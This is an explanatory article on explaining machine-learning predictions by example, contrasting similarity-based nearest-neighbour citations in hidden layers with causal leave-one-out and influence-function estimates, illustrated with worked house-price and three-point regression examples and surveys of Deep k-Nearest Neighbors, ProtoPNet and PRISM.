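# Explaining a model's predictions by example: nearest neighbours in hidden layers and the influence of training examples

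## What an explanation by example claims

An explanation by example accounts for a machine-learning model's prediction by citing known cases, usually from the model's training data. A doctor who wants to know why a program labelled a scan as showing a malignant tumour might get five earlier scans with their diagnoses, whereas other kinds of explanation would highlight regions of the image or describe the model's internal parts. Some methods search the training data for the scans that the model represents most similarly to the new one. Others estimate how the prediction would have changed if a given scan had been left out of the training data.

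If the program prints the five scans under the caption "the model treats this case like these", it is making a claim about similarity in the trained model. Anyone with access to the model can check this by comparing what it computes for the new scan with what it computes for the other five. The caption "without these examples the model would have answered differently" would instead make a causal claim about training. The direct way to check that is to train a second model on everything except those five scans and run it on the new scan. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023), a survey of the field, uses "similar examples" for the training cases closest to the new one for the model, and "influential instances" for those with the highest impact on the trained model. A doctor who asks "why malignant?" will probably accept either caption as an answer, although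 either can be true when the other is false.

### The two claims on five houses

Retraining a tumour classifier takes a lot of computing, but a pocket calculator is enough to retrain a small model of house prices. The example here uses five past sales with invented figures. Each sale is a training example, which pairs an input (the size of the house) with the known answer (its price). The model is a straight line, price = *a* + *b* × size. Training adjusts the numbers *a* and *b*, called parameters, to reduce the loss, which measures how badly the model does on an example. Here the loss is the squared gap between the predicted and the actual price. The line with the smallest total loss over the five sales has *a* = €275,000 and *b* = €1,000 per square metre, so it predicts a price of €475,000 for a new house of 200 m².

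For each sale, the table lists the difference in size from the new house and how much refitting the line without that sale changes the €475,000 prediction. This change is the sale's leave-one-out effect.

| Training example | Difference in size | Prediction without it | Leave-one-out effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m², €200,000 | 150 m² | €496,400 | +€21,400 |
| 100 m², €400,000 | 100 m² | €470,200 | −€4,800 |
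| 150 m², €600,000 | 50 m² | €433,500 | −€41,500 |
| 200 m², €475,000 | 0 | €475,000 | 0 |
| 300 m², €500,000 | 100 m² | €572,500 | +€97,500 |

An estate agent would cite the 200 m² sale, and the similarity claim would be exactly right because the model uses only size. But the causal claim would be false. The best-fitting line through the other four sales already passes exactly through this one, so deleting it doesn't change the line. The most influential sale is a 300 m² house that sold cheaply for its size and pulls the line down for larger houses.

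Leave-one-out effects also depend on what else is in the data. If the records held two identical sales of the 300 m² house, the model would predict about €459,800. Deleting one copy would raise the prediction by about €15,200, but deleting both would raise it by about €112,700. Someone who tested the copies one at a time would conclude that neither mattered much. A causal claim about a group of examples is therefore separate from the claims about its members, and adding up the individual effects can give a badly wrong total.

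The gradient of an example is the direction and rate at which its loss changes as the parameters change. The 200 m² sale lies exactly on the line, so its loss and gradient are both zero, and no small change to *a* or *b* would improve the fit there. An influence function, a formula that estimates the leave-one-out effect from gradients without retraining, correctly gives this sale a score of zero. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an objection by Hammoudeh and Lowd that the same calculation, applied to large networks, ranks confidently predicted training examples as uninfluential. Some of those examples may be the ones a person would pick as the best match.

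### The same claims in a neural network

A neural network replaces the straight line with many layers of arithmetic. A hidden layer, which is any layer between the input and the output, turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list. The list it produces for one input to the network is that input's hidden vector. Two scans with very different pixels can have close hidden vectors if the network has learned to ignore their differences. Methods for finding similar cases therefore usually look for nearest neighbours, the training examples with the closest hidden vectors, instead of comparing pixels. Poché and colleagues point out that a person can learn about the data from distances between raw inputs, but little about the model.

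Developers often train a network first on a large general collection (pretraining) and then on a smaller set that suits the task, such as labelled scans (fine-tuning). Both stages shape the hidden vectors, so a similarity claim reflects both. A causal claim has to be specific to a stage, because retraining without one labelled scan may mean repeating only the fine-tuning from the same pretrained network.

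People easily move from a claim about similarity to a claim about cause. *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) describes an image network that classified a handwritten 6 as a 0. The image's nearest neighbours in the training data were labelled 0 but looked like 6s, and the paper explains the error by the image's resemblance to them. This is sound as a claim about similarity. A developer would naturally also conclude that the odd labels caused the mistake. That may well be true, but the neighbours alone do not establish it, since other images labelled 0 might have led the network to the same answer. To find out, the developer would have to delete or relabel the suspect images and retrain the network.

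### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it looks convincing to a person, whether or not it is faithful. In *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) treat these as separate requirements and offer measures of faithfulness. One of them, consistency, is the probability that an input with the same explanation also gets the same prediction. Suppose the program justifies its labels for 100 new scans by citing the same earlier scan, and the model calls 90 malignant and 10 benign. Consistency is then 0.9 for each malignant scan and 0.1 for each benign one. A low value suggests that the cited case does not go with the prediction, but a high value is only partly reassuring, because consistency is measured without retraining the model, which leaves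 the causal claim untested.

Cited cases tend to seem plausible because they are real scans or real sales. But a person has to guess in what respect a cited case resembles the new one. Poché and colleagues give the example of two objects that are both red and round. The person may think the comparison is about colour when the model relies on shape, and so draw the wrong lesson from a correct example.

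One way to guarantee faithfulness is to let the cited examples make the prediction. Su, Li and Lease (2023), in *Interpretable by Design*, pass hidden vectors from a fine-tuned language model to a simple classifier, such as one that finds the five nearest training examples and adopts the majority label. If the system shows all five, it shows every example that voted. The guarantee covers only the vote, and how the network produced the hidden vectors remains opaque. It also doesn't turn the similarity claim into a causal one. If all five neighbours vote for the same label and one is deleted while the hidden vectors stay fixed, the sixth-nearest example takes its place and the vote is at worst four to one. The prediction therefore didn't depend on any single neighbour, even though all five contributed to it.

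Su and colleagues class influence functions as unfaithful because they only estimate, after the fact, what mattered. That seems too hasty, because the test of a claim about what training contributed is what happens when the model is retrained, and an estimate can predict that well or badly.

### Where the two ideas came from

Explaining by similar cases is older than the neural networks it is now applied to. Case-based reasoning, in which a program solves a new problem by adapting the solutions of stored ones, goes back to Roger Schank and his students around the early 1980s, according to *When Collective Knowledge Meets Crowd Knowledge in a Smart City*. The standard cycle is to retrieve the most similar cases, reuse their solution, revise it if necessary, and retain the result for next time. The retrieved cases are themselves the explanation, according to *CogCBR*, a paper on screening patients'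 gait for neurodegenerative disease, because the program worked from them. Once trained, an ordinary neural network works from its parameters alone and consults no stored cases, so anyone who wants to explain it by cases must first find a way to connect the network to them.

Two groups proposed such a connection in 1999. In South Korea, Shin and Park set each input feature to zero in turn, recorded how much the network's prediction changed, averaged this over the training data, and used the averages as weights in a search for similar cases. In the United States, Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues (1999), in *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods*, used the trained model itself to measure the distance between cases. Their network predicted which pneumonia patients would die. For a new patient, they took the activations of the hidden layer, here called the hidden vector,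 and looked for the training patients whose hidden vectors were closest in straight-line distance. Keane and Kenny note that the paper gives no detailed results and no trials with users. But they found that by 2019 reviews of explanation methods regularly cited it as the standard paper on case-based explanation, without mentioning the Korean work, which had run comparative tests.

Lipton (2016) popularised the name "explanation by example" in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, which treats it as one of several kinds of post-hoc explanation, added to a finished model without showing how the model works. His example is a tumour classified as malignant "because to the model it looks a lot like these other tumors". Lipton saw a precedent in doctors who cite case studies to support a treatment plan. He also warned that people who tune post-hoc explanations to satisfy an audience may, deliberately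 or not, produce misleading but plausible ones.

The causal claim has a different ancestry, in statistics. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studied what is essentially the derivative of an estimate with respect to the data: how fast a result moves when a little more weight falls on one point. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, approached the matter by deletion, comparing the fitted parameters with and without each observation. For ordinary linear regression he showed that nobody needs to refit the model to do this. The distance that the parameters move is

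*D* = (*t*² / *p*) × (variance of the predicted value / variance of the residual),

where the residual is the gap between the observed and the predicted value, *t* is that gap divided by its standard error, and *p* is the number of parameters. The variance ratio is large for observations with unusual inputs. A point needs some of both to matter. The 200 m² house has *t* = 0 and therefore *D* = 0.

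Cook tried the measure on data relating six economic variables to American employment from 1947 to 1962. The regression fits 1956 worst (*t* = 1.83), but that year's *D* is only 0.23. The most influential year is 1951, with a *D* of 0.61, and it would not have stood out on either factor alone. Cook remarked that 1951 was the first full year of the Korean War. He also extended the measure to a single prediction by comparing the predicted value at a chosen input with and without one data point, the same comparison as in the house table.

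Deletion and derivatives do not fit together perfectly. Cook (1986) wrote that the influence curve "may be more of a hindrance than a help" for diagnostics of his kind. Machine learning researchers still adopted the derivative, because refitting a large network once per training example takes too much computation. Deng and colleagues credit Koh and Liang with bringing influence functions to deep learning in 2017.

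### The decisions behind an explanation

Anyone who explains a prediction by example has to decide which question the example should answer. A buyer who wonders whether €475,000 is reasonable needs to see the 200 m² sale. A developer who suspects that the model undervalues large houses would learn nothing from that sale and needs to see the 300 m² one instead.

The question then limits how examples can be scored. Scoring by similarity requires choosing a hidden layer and a measure of distance. For causal claims, Deng and colleagues separate three choices: what to attribute (such as a predicted probability or the loss on one test case), what to attribute it to (single examples, groups, individual words or whole datasets), and which measure of influence to use. Many of these measures give positive scores to examples that reinforce the model's behaviour and negative scores to those that oppose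 it.

The right test for a score depends on whether it is meant to measure causal influence or similarity. Retraining without the highest-scoring examples tests a causal score directly, but takes extra compute. It does not test a similarity score, which can be accurate even if removing the similar examples would not change the prediction. Similarity scores can be tested on the trained model, for example by checking whether inputs with the same cited neighbour get the same prediction.

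The next step is choosing which examples to show. Su and colleagues write that showing every example that contributed to the prediction keeps the explanation faithful but can overwhelm the reader, while showing only a few makes it simpler but less complete. Leaving out the examples that point to a different prediction also makes the explanation less complete, and can make a doubtful prediction look certain.

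Finally, the choice depends on who will read the explanation. A radiologist, unlike most patients, can judge whether two scans are alike in a way that matters medically. A developer can act on a causal score by correcting a label and retraining the model, but that is of little use to a radiologist who has to make a decision that afternoon. If the training data consists of private medical records, outsiders may have no right to see the cases.

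## Finding the nearest neighbours in a hidden layer

To find the training examples that a network represents most like a new input, a developer first runs the whole training set through the trained network and stores each example's hidden vector. The developer then runs the new input through the same network and finds the *k* training examples whose stored vectors are closest to the new input's. Those examples, shown with their labels, are the explanation. The method takes little compute because it doesn't require retraining the network or computing gradients. Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, found it about 300 times faster than influence functions on training sets of under 2,000 examples, and the gap grew on larger ones.

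The storage needed depends on how many numbers the layer outputs. If a hidden layer outputs 500 numbers per image, the vectors for 50,000 images take up about 100 megabytes at four bytes per number. An early layer of an image network may output 50,000 numbers per image, for a total of 10 gigabytes. The pretraining text of a large language model can run to trillions of words, and searching it requires other methods.

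### Choosing the layer

Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025) compared the layers of ResNet18, a standard image network, in *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*. They count 20 convolutional layers in the network (layers that detect local patterns across an image). They trained it separately on three sets of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). Their procedure, EBE-DNN, takes the hidden vectors from one layer, finds the *k* nearest training images, and predicts the most common label among them. Each of these *k* images gets a weight of 1/*k* in the explanation, and all other training images get zero.

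For a photograph of a blue car on a white background, the neighbours in the early layers shared its colours and smooth surfaces but not much of its structure. In the middle layers, they had similar bonnets, headlights and wheels. In the last few layers, they shared its category more than its appearance, and some bore little resemblance to it apart from having wheels.

The last hidden layer's matches should reflect the network's prediction more faithfully than the middle layers' matches, though a person would probably find the middle layers' matches the most convincing. Usually only one linear step separates the last hidden layer from the prediction, so two images with nearly identical vectors there must get nearly identical outputs. Layer 9's output, by contrast, passes through eleven more convolutional layers, which may discard the features that made two cars close.

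Dong and colleagues judged layers differently, by how often the neighbours' vote gave the correct label. On MNIST the vote was more accurate than ResNet18 for every layer but one. On Fashion-MNIST this held for only some layers, and on both datasets the middle layers did best. On CIFAR-10 the vote was as accurate as the network with layer 16 or 19, but much less accurate with layer 15, where the neighbours of the car included images from several other classes. Adjacent layers can therefore give very different explanations, and a developer who picks a layer without testing it may pick a poor one. The choice of *k* mattered much less than the choice of layer.

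The accuracy of the neighbours' vote is a doubtful guide to choosing a layer if the aim is to explain the network's own predictions. If the network and the vote are each right on 93% of images, they could still give different labels on up to 14% of them, and for those images the neighbours would be explaining a prediction the network didn't make. Counting how often the vote agrees with the network would be a more direct guide.

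The paper also describes its explanations as highly concentrated, with a few examples carrying all the weight. With the recommended *k* = 10 on CIFAR-10, ten of the 50,000 training images have a weight of 0.1 each. But the developer sets that concentration by choosing *k*. The useful finding is that a vote among so few images can be as accurate as the network, though this doesn't mean that ResNet18 itself depends on ten images.

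### From a text to a single vector

A network that processes text produces a hidden vector for every token (a word or part of one), but the search needs one vector per text. Mean pooling produces this vector by averaging the token vectors, and max pooling does so by taking the highest value in each coordinate. For a two-token text with vectors (1,4) and (3,0), mean pooling gives (2,2) and max pooling gives (3,4).

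BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used language models, put a special marker at the start of every text, so texts can also be compared by the marker's vector. Rajani and colleagues tested this against both kinds of pooling and found that the marker's vector from the last layer worked best. This fits the argument about faithfulness, since a classifier built on these models usually takes only the marker's vector as input. Averaging over the tokens would then compare texts partly on numbers that the classifier doesn't use.

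### Choosing the distance measure

Suppose the new input has the hidden vector (3,4) and the training set has only three examples, P, Q and R. Each of three common measures ranks a different example as nearest to the new input.

| Training example | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (6,8) | 5.00 | **1.00** | 50 |
| Q (4,3) | **1.41** | 0.96 | 24 |
| R (12,5) | 9.06 | 0.86 | **56** |

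Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two vectors, and Q comes first because it is the closest to the new vector. Cosine similarity compares only the vectors' directions. P points in the same direction as the new vector, so it gets the maximum score of 1 even though it is twice as long. The dot product multiplies the two vectors position by position and adds up the results, which for R gives 3 × 12 + 4 × 5 = 56. Longer vectors tend to get higher scores on this measure, and R is the longest.

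Dong and colleagues used cosine similarity because it suits vectors with many numbers and ignores changes of overall scale, which several operations inside a network can introduce. But a vector's length may carry information. In many classifiers, doubling the last hidden vector roughly doubles the gaps between the scores of the possible labels. A training example whose vector points in the same direction as the new input's but is twice as long might therefore get the same label with much more certainty, and Euclidean distance would reflect that difference in length.

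The dot product is appealing because networks themselves compute with it, but it is an odd measure of similarity. Q's dot product with itself is 25, while its dot product with R is 63, so Q isn't its own nearest neighbour. A few training examples with very long vectors may appear in many explanations. Hanawa and colleagues have tested how such measures compare in practice.

How the developer prepares the vectors can matter as much as the choice of measure. Rajani and colleagues standardise each number in a vector by subtracting its mean over the training set and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise, positions whose values vary widely would dominate the distances. If the developer standardises the vectors in the table, P's cosine similarity to the new input drops from 1.00 to −0.18, and Q comes first with 0.93. Both rankings correctly use "cosine similarity in the last hidden layer",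 so a reader can't tell from a caption in those words which case the program would cite.

A small *k* keeps the explanation readable, but a single mislabelled example can then decide the vote. One compromise is to give closer neighbours more weight. Rajani and colleagues weight each neighbour in proportion to exp(−*d*/*T*), where *d* is the squared distance and *T* is a setting the developer tunes. Suppose the three nearest scans have squared distances of 1, 2 and 4, and the nearest is malignant and the others benign. With *T* = 1 the nearest gets 71% of the weight and the vote is malignant, but with *T* = 10 it gets 38% and the vote is benign. A person who sees only the three scans can't tell which setting the program used.

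### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, avoid choosing a layer by searching in all of them. They reason that when a network mislabels an input, some layer must have moved it away from examples of the right class and towards examples of the wrong one. The labels of its neighbours should then change partway through the network, and the disagreement can serve as a warning. The trained network stays as it is, and the method adds these steps:

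1. Store the hidden vectors of the training set at every layer.
2. For a new input, find the *k* nearest training examples in each layer. Papernot and McDaniel use cosine similarity with locality-sensitive hashing, which tends to put similar vectors in the same bucket, so that the program needs to compare the new vector with only a shortlist. The shortlist may occasionally miss the true nearest neighbour.
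3. For each possible label, count the neighbours in all layers that have a different label.
4. Make the same count for every example in a calibration set, using its correct label. These are labelled examples that the developer has kept out of training.
5. For each possible label, work out what share of the calibration examples have a count at least as high as the new input's. Predict the label with the largest share. That share is the prediction's credibility, and its confidence is 1 minus the second-largest share.

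Suppose a network with two layers and *k* = 5 has to classify a new scan as malignant or benign. In the first layer all 5 neighbours are malignant, and in the second layer 3 are, so 2 neighbours disagree with "malignant" and 8 disagree with "benign". If 20 of 100 calibration scans have 2 or more neighbours that disagree with their correct label, the credibility of "malignant" is 0.20. If only 1 calibration scan has 8 or more, the confidence is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. So "malignant" has far better support than "benign", but the training data supports it less well than it supports the correct labels of 80 of the 100 calibration scans.

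Credibility is a rank among the calibration examples, not the chance that the prediction is right. If new scans come from the same source as the calibration examples, the correct label will score 0.20 or less in up to about a fifth of cases, however accurate the network is. A hospital that sent every scan scoring 0.20 or less to a second doctor might therefore be sending many ordinary scans that the program had labelled correctly.

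Papernot and McDaniel tested the method on MNIST, on photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and on traffic signs, with *k* = 75 and 750 or 850 calibration images. Its accuracy stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the original network's. They then tried images of a kind absent from the training data. When they gave the MNIST network letters, the average credibility was 6%, while the network's softmax probability for its top label averaged 33%. When they gave the SVHN network pictures of animals and vehicles, the averages were 15% and 52%.

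These averages make credibility look a little better than it is, because the two scores use different scales. On ordinary house numbers, credibility ranged widely, while the softmax probability was almost always above 80%. A credibility threshold that rejects most strange images may therefore also reject many ordinary ones. It would be more informative to compare how many ordinary images each score rejects when both reject the same number of strange ones.

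The results on adversarial examples, images an attacker has altered slightly to cause a mistake, depended heavily on the attack. The neighbour method raised the digit network's accuracy from 0.7% to 94.4% against one attack, but only from 0.7% to 16.8% against another. Papernot and McDaniel say that most of the remaining errors had low credibility, so a user could have disregarded them.

They also tested an attack by someone who knows the method and the training set. The attacker alters an image until its first-layer vector resembles that of an image from another class. This changed the prediction for 19.6% of the digits and 70.0% of the house numbers. They report that the successful alterations were often visible, and that many of the images had become ambiguous or looked like the wrong digit. That is a reasonable defence of the method, but 70% is a high rate, and the claim about what a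 person would see is based on looking at sample images.

The results of Dong and colleagues suggest another weakness in Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, which counts every layer equally. A layer like their layer 15, where neighbours come from many classes, would add disagreeing labels for many inputs. The calibration examples would have the same extra disagreement, so the ranking would stay fair on average, but a real warning sign in a better layer would be harder to notice.

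With 75 neighbours per layer, the method produces a readable score but too many examples to look at. To explain a single prediction, Papernot and McDaniel instead used only the last hidden layer and showed ten images. They examined a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which a well-known network had labelled as basketball. Earlier researchers had linked this error to a bias about skin colour. The ten nearest training images in the predicted class showed seven black and three white basketball players, with a ball in the air much like the football. When Papernot and McDaniel cropped out the football, the prediction changed to "racket", and the ten neighbours were all white tennis players on green lawns.

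They conclude that the ball contributed to the first prediction, perhaps alongside skin colour. The neighbours couldn't have established this, because most of the basketball players shared both features with the photograph. The crop gave better evidence because it was an experiment on the input. Restricting the search to the predicted class also excluded images with other labels, so all ten neighbours would have had the predicted label whatever the network had computed.

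### Neighbours in text classification

Wallace and colleagues applied the method to text classification in 2018, according to Su and colleagues. Rajani and colleagues later used a simpler version, with only the last layer, for natural language inference, the task of determining whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They use the network's prediction when its top probability is above a threshold, and the neighbours' weighted vote otherwise. The neighbours are therefore a true explanation by construction only in the uncertain cases, where their vote determines the prediction.

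In one example from Rajani and colleagues, the first sentence has a man in a white shirt and an orange shirt jumping into the air, and the second says that a man's feet are not touching the ground. The second follows from the first, but BERT, fine-tuned on 1,666 sentence pairs, labelled the pair a contradiction. The four nearest training pairs were all contradictions, and each mentioned the colours of someone's clothes. The researchers suspected that BERT had come to associate colours with contradiction. They checked this with LIME, which alters the words of an input to see which ones affect the prediction, and it also gave the colour words a lot of weight.

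They then trained BERT on a larger set that included pairs edited just enough to change their labels. The model now classified the pair about the jumping man correctly. The pair's nearest neighbours were now ones in which the second sentence contained "not" and followed from the first, rather than ones with colours in common. These neighbours seem more relevant to the correct label, though the model may be using "not" as another shortcut. For a different test pair, the extra data seemed to have introduced a false link between "not" and contradiction.

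Rajani and colleagues also checked whether the examples that the search returns most often matter to training. They removed the most frequently retrieved 10% of the 1,666 pairs and retrained BERT. Performance fell by 4.6%, compared with 1.2% when they removed the same number at random, so frequent neighbours seem to matter more than average examples. This finding concerns the training set as a whole and doesn't establish that any particular prediction depended on the neighbours shown beside it.

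### Letting the neighbours decide

A developer can avoid a mismatch between the prediction and the neighbours' vote by using the vote as the prediction. EBE-DNN works this way if the developer uses its output in place of ResNet18's. So does the neighbour classifier of Su and colleagues, which the October 2024 version of their paper calls a wrapper box. They also tried a decision tree, which sorts inputs by yes/no rules and takes a vote among the training examples sorted into the same group as the new input. They tried a third method, which groups the training examples into a few clusters and gives a new input the label of the nearest cluster.

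The neighbour vote was nearly as accurate as the original network. On ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements, it did as well or slightly better for all three fine-tuned language models. But with DeBERTa, the strongest of the three, the share of toxic statements that the system caught fell from 73.9% to 68.3%, even though overall accuracy rose by one percentage point. Harmless statements are about three times as common as toxic ones in this collection, so improvement on them can outweigh a decline on the toxic statements that a moderator cares about.

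Su and colleagues also measured how many training examples would have to be deleted to change a prediction, because a person contesting a decision might ask for such a deletion. With the neighbour vote, their search always found a set whose deletion changed the prediction. For the toxic statements, the median set had 211 examples, about 3% of the training data. With the cluster method, the median was 6,377, almost all of the data. A person who disproves a single neighbour will therefore rarely change the prediction.

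This test removed the 211 examples from the vote but kept the hidden vectors fixed. Those examples had also helped train the network that produces the vectors, so retraining it without them might move every other vector too. The test shows that deleting the examples is enough to change the vote, but it doesn't show how the whole system would behave if they had never been in the dataset.

### Prototype networks

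A vote over the whole training set requires the developer to keep that set available for as long as the system runs. Prototype networks instead learn a limited number of reference vectors, called prototypes, during training. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, an influential prototype network for images. It divides an image into patches and compares the hidden vector of each patch with every prototype. It keeps the best match for each prototype and scores each class by a sum of these matches, with learned weights. During training, ProtoPNet also replaces each prototype with the hidden vector of the nearest training patch, so the system can display a piece of a real image for every term in the sum.

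In Chen and colleagues' bird examples, the image patches closest to one prototype were all heads of black-footed albatrosses, and those closest to another were yellow stripes on the wings of golden-winged warblers. They report that a prototype's nearest patches generally show the same thing and mostly come from a single class. They argue that explaining an ordinary network with prototypes chosen afterwards may be unfaithful because the network doesn't use those prototypes in its computation. ProtoPNet uses its prototypes to compute its predictions. This design sacrificed some accuracy, since even several ProtoPNets combined fell short of the best networks of the time, although Chen and colleagues thought that more training effort might narrow the gap.

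*Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to models that generate text. Its design, PRISM, changes only the last stage of a language model. An ordinary model turns its final hidden vector into a score for every possible next token. PRISM first compares the hidden vector with thousands of learned prototypes by cosine similarity and keeps the most similar ones, for instance 32 of 16,384. It multiplies each of these by its similarity and adds them up to approximate the hidden vector. It also keeps the residual, which is the difference between the hidden vector and this sum. Since the scoring step is linear, each token's score splits exactly into one part for each prototype kept and one for the residual.

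In one example, a small PRISM model trained on children's stories has to predict the word after "with a little" in a sentence about fixing something broken. One prototype, whose nearest training passages contain stock phrases, mainly raises the score for "bit". Another raises the scores for "love", "care" and "effort", and two more raise the score for "help". Twelve other prototypes and the residual make up the rest of each word's score.

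Made-up numbers make it easier to see how much that last part matters. Let the final hidden vector be (3,4) and the two active prototypes be (3,0) and (0,4), whose cosine similarities to it are 0.6 and 0.8. Weighted by these similarities, the prototypes sum to (1.8, 3.2), which leaves a residual of (1.2, 0.8). Suppose the model scores the token "help" by adding the two numbers of a vector, and the token "love" by multiplying the second number by 1.6.

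| Token | First prototype | Second prototype | Residual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "help" | 1.80 | 3.20 | 2.00 | 7.00 |
| "love" | 0 | 5.12 | 1.28 | 6.40 |

The model ranks "help" above "love", but only because of the residual, which has no training examples attached to it. The two prototypes alone give "love" the higher score, 5.12 to 5.00, so an explanation that left out the residual column would present evidence for the wrong word.

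Ley and colleagues measured how much the residual matters in the children's-story model. Removing it raised the loss from 1.25 to 1.89, while removing the prototypes raised it by about 8. The prototypes clearly matter more, but the increase of 0.64 from removing the residual still means that the model typically gives the correct next token only about half the probability it did before.

A PRISM prototype is not a training example either. Ley and colleagues left out ProtoPNet's replacement step because a passage has only one actual next token, while a prototype has to stand for a range of plausible ones. Instead, they added two terms to the training loss that pull prototypes and hidden vectors towards each other. On the children's stories, these terms raised the average similarity between a prototype and its closest real hidden vector from 0.18 to 0.99 and barely worsened the model's predictions.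 The user sees the passages nearest to the prototype. So the prototype's contribution to the score is exact, but its link to those passages rests on similarity, as in other nearest-neighbour methods, though here the similarity is high.

The loss in accuracy varies with the model and the data. Ley and colleagues compared PRISM with ordinary models of the same design, each trained on 10 billion tokens, and averaged the results over seven sets of test questions. The table shows some of these results beside those for the neighbour votes.

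| System | Task | Ordinary network | Neighbours or prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-Nearest Neighbors (Papernot and McDaniel) | House numbers | 90.6% | 90.9% |
| Neighbour vote on BART (Su and colleagues) | Toxic statements | 80.9% | 81.6% |
| Neighbour vote on DeBERTa (Su and colleagues) | Sentence pairs | 91.8% | 91.0% |
| PRISM, 760 million parameters (Ley and colleagues) | Seven question sets | 47.4% | 45.2% |
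| PRISM, 1.6 billion, educational web text (Ley and colleagues) | Seven question sets | 48.9% | 49.0% |
| PRISM, 1.6 billion, mixed web text (Ley and colleagues) | Seven question sets | 49.7% | 47.3% |

On the mixed web text, PRISM matched the ordinary model only after training on 50 billion tokens, five times as many. The near-tie on educational text is encouraging, but it comes from what Ley and colleagues call a later, stronger run, which used different prototype settings from the smaller models. We therefore can't conclude from these figures that the performance gap shrinks as models get larger.

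When Ley and colleagues added prototypes to a finished model by fine-tuning, the similarity between the prototypes and real hidden vectors never exceeded 0.47. A developer who wants a close match has to train the model from scratch, whereas a neighbour vote works with any network whose hidden vectors the developer can read.

### When the network's likeness is not a person's

A citation can mislead even when it is true by construction, because two images can have close hidden vectors without looking alike to a person. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) raise this objection in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* and demonstrate it with two experiments on ProtoPNet, in which specially crafted noise and artefacts from ordinary JPEG compression each distorted the model's comparisons.

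The compression result is the more worrying of the two because the problem can arise without an attacker. If a hospital's training scans of one disease mostly came from a machine that compresses its images, a network might place a new scan near them because of the compression. A doctor comparing the new scan with one of its neighbours would see vaguely similar shadows and conclude that the network had matched the scans by their shadows.

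An absurd match can alert a developer to a fault in the network, because it reflects a high similarity that ProtoPNet really did compute. This only helps when the match looks absurd, and the match between the two scans with similar shadows doesn't. Such cases may be exceptions among ordinary images, where Chen and colleagues found that a prototype's nearest patches were generally alike. But that finding doesn't cover the images Hoffmann and colleagues studied, which were changed in ways that a person would ignore.

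Comparing vectors at several layers may give some protection, since Papernot and McDaniel found that an attacker who had to change the neighbours in the first layer often altered the image visibly. Developers can also train on noisy and compressed copies of their images, which deals with the disturbances they anticipated. The hospital could test for the compression problem without retraining by saving the new scan at several compression levels and checking whether the program still cites the same cases.

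## Estimating the effect of removing a training example

A training example may be one of a new input's nearest neighbours even if the model would have made the same prediction without it. The direct way to check is to retrain the model without that example and measure how the prediction changes, which is called the example's leave-one-out effect. Doing this for all *n* training examples takes *n* + 1 training runs. With 55,000 training images and a model that trains in one minute, that comes to 38 days.

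According to the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a developer can store the retrained models and reuse them for every later prediction. This requires keeping one model per training example. The survey also notes that an example's effect can depend on the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. Fitting a straight line involves no random choices, so each example in that case has a single leave-one-out effect.

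### Deriving the influence function

Influence functions avoid this retraining. Koh and Liang (2017) derive them in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* by first giving one example slightly more weight, a much smaller change than removing it.

Let *R* be the average loss over the *n* training examples. Training has found the parameters where *R* is lowest. The Hessian *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of *R* at that point, and it describes how sharply the loss curves upwards in each direction. The derivation then takes four steps:

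1. Add a small extra weight ε to one example. If *L* is the loss on that example, training now has to minimise *R* + ε*L*.
2. Find how the optimum moves. At the old parameters the slope of *R* is zero, but the extra term adds a slope of ε*g*, where *g* is the example's gradient. Moving the parameters by a small amount Δ changes the slope of *R* by about *H*Δ. The new minimum lies where the two cancel out, so Δ = −ε*H*⁻¹*g*.
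3. Carry this over to the test prediction. If *v* is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the parameters, the prediction changes by about *v* · Δ.
4. Set ε to −1/*n*. Each example has a weight of 1/*n* in the average, so this removes it completely.

The result is

estimated change in the prediction = (1/*n*) *v* · *H*⁻¹*g*.

The gradient *g* measures how strongly the example pulls on the parameters. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as accounting for the "resistance" of the other training examples. The same pull moves the parameters further in directions that barely worsen the fit to the rest of the data.

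Step 2 assumes that the parameters are at a true minimum, since otherwise the slope of *R* isn't zero to begin with, and that the Hessian *H* is invertible. In the model *y* = (*a* + *b*)*x*, *H* has no inverse, because the predictions depend only on the sum of *a* and *b*, so the loss is flat along any change that keeps the sum fixed. Step 4 treats removal as a small change, although the formula is exact only for an infinitesimal one. The loss must also have second derivatives.

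Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) write in *Under the Influence* that neural networks usually violate the assumptions about the minimum and the Hessian. The common remedy for the Hessian is damping, which adds a small constant λ to its diagonal to make it invertible. Deng and colleagues cite evidence that the accuracy of the estimates is sensitive to λ, and that too small a value can make the estimates much worse.

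### A worked example with three points

As an example, we can use squared loss to fit the model *y* = θ*x*, a line through the origin with one parameter, to three points: A (1,2), B (2,3) and C (3,2). The loss is lowest when θ is the sum of *xy* divided by the sum of *x*², which is 14/14 = 1. The model therefore predicts 1 for a new input of *x* = 1.

To estimate the effect of removing C, we compute the gradient of its loss, (2 − 3θ)². At θ = 1, the gradient is 6. The second derivatives of the three losses are 2, 8 and 18, so their average, *H*, is 28/3. The prediction at *x* = 1 is θ itself, so *v* = 1. The formula gives an estimated change of (1/3) × (3/28) × 6 = 0.214, so the estimated prediction without C is 1.214. Refitting the line to A and B gives a prediction of 8/5 = 1.6.

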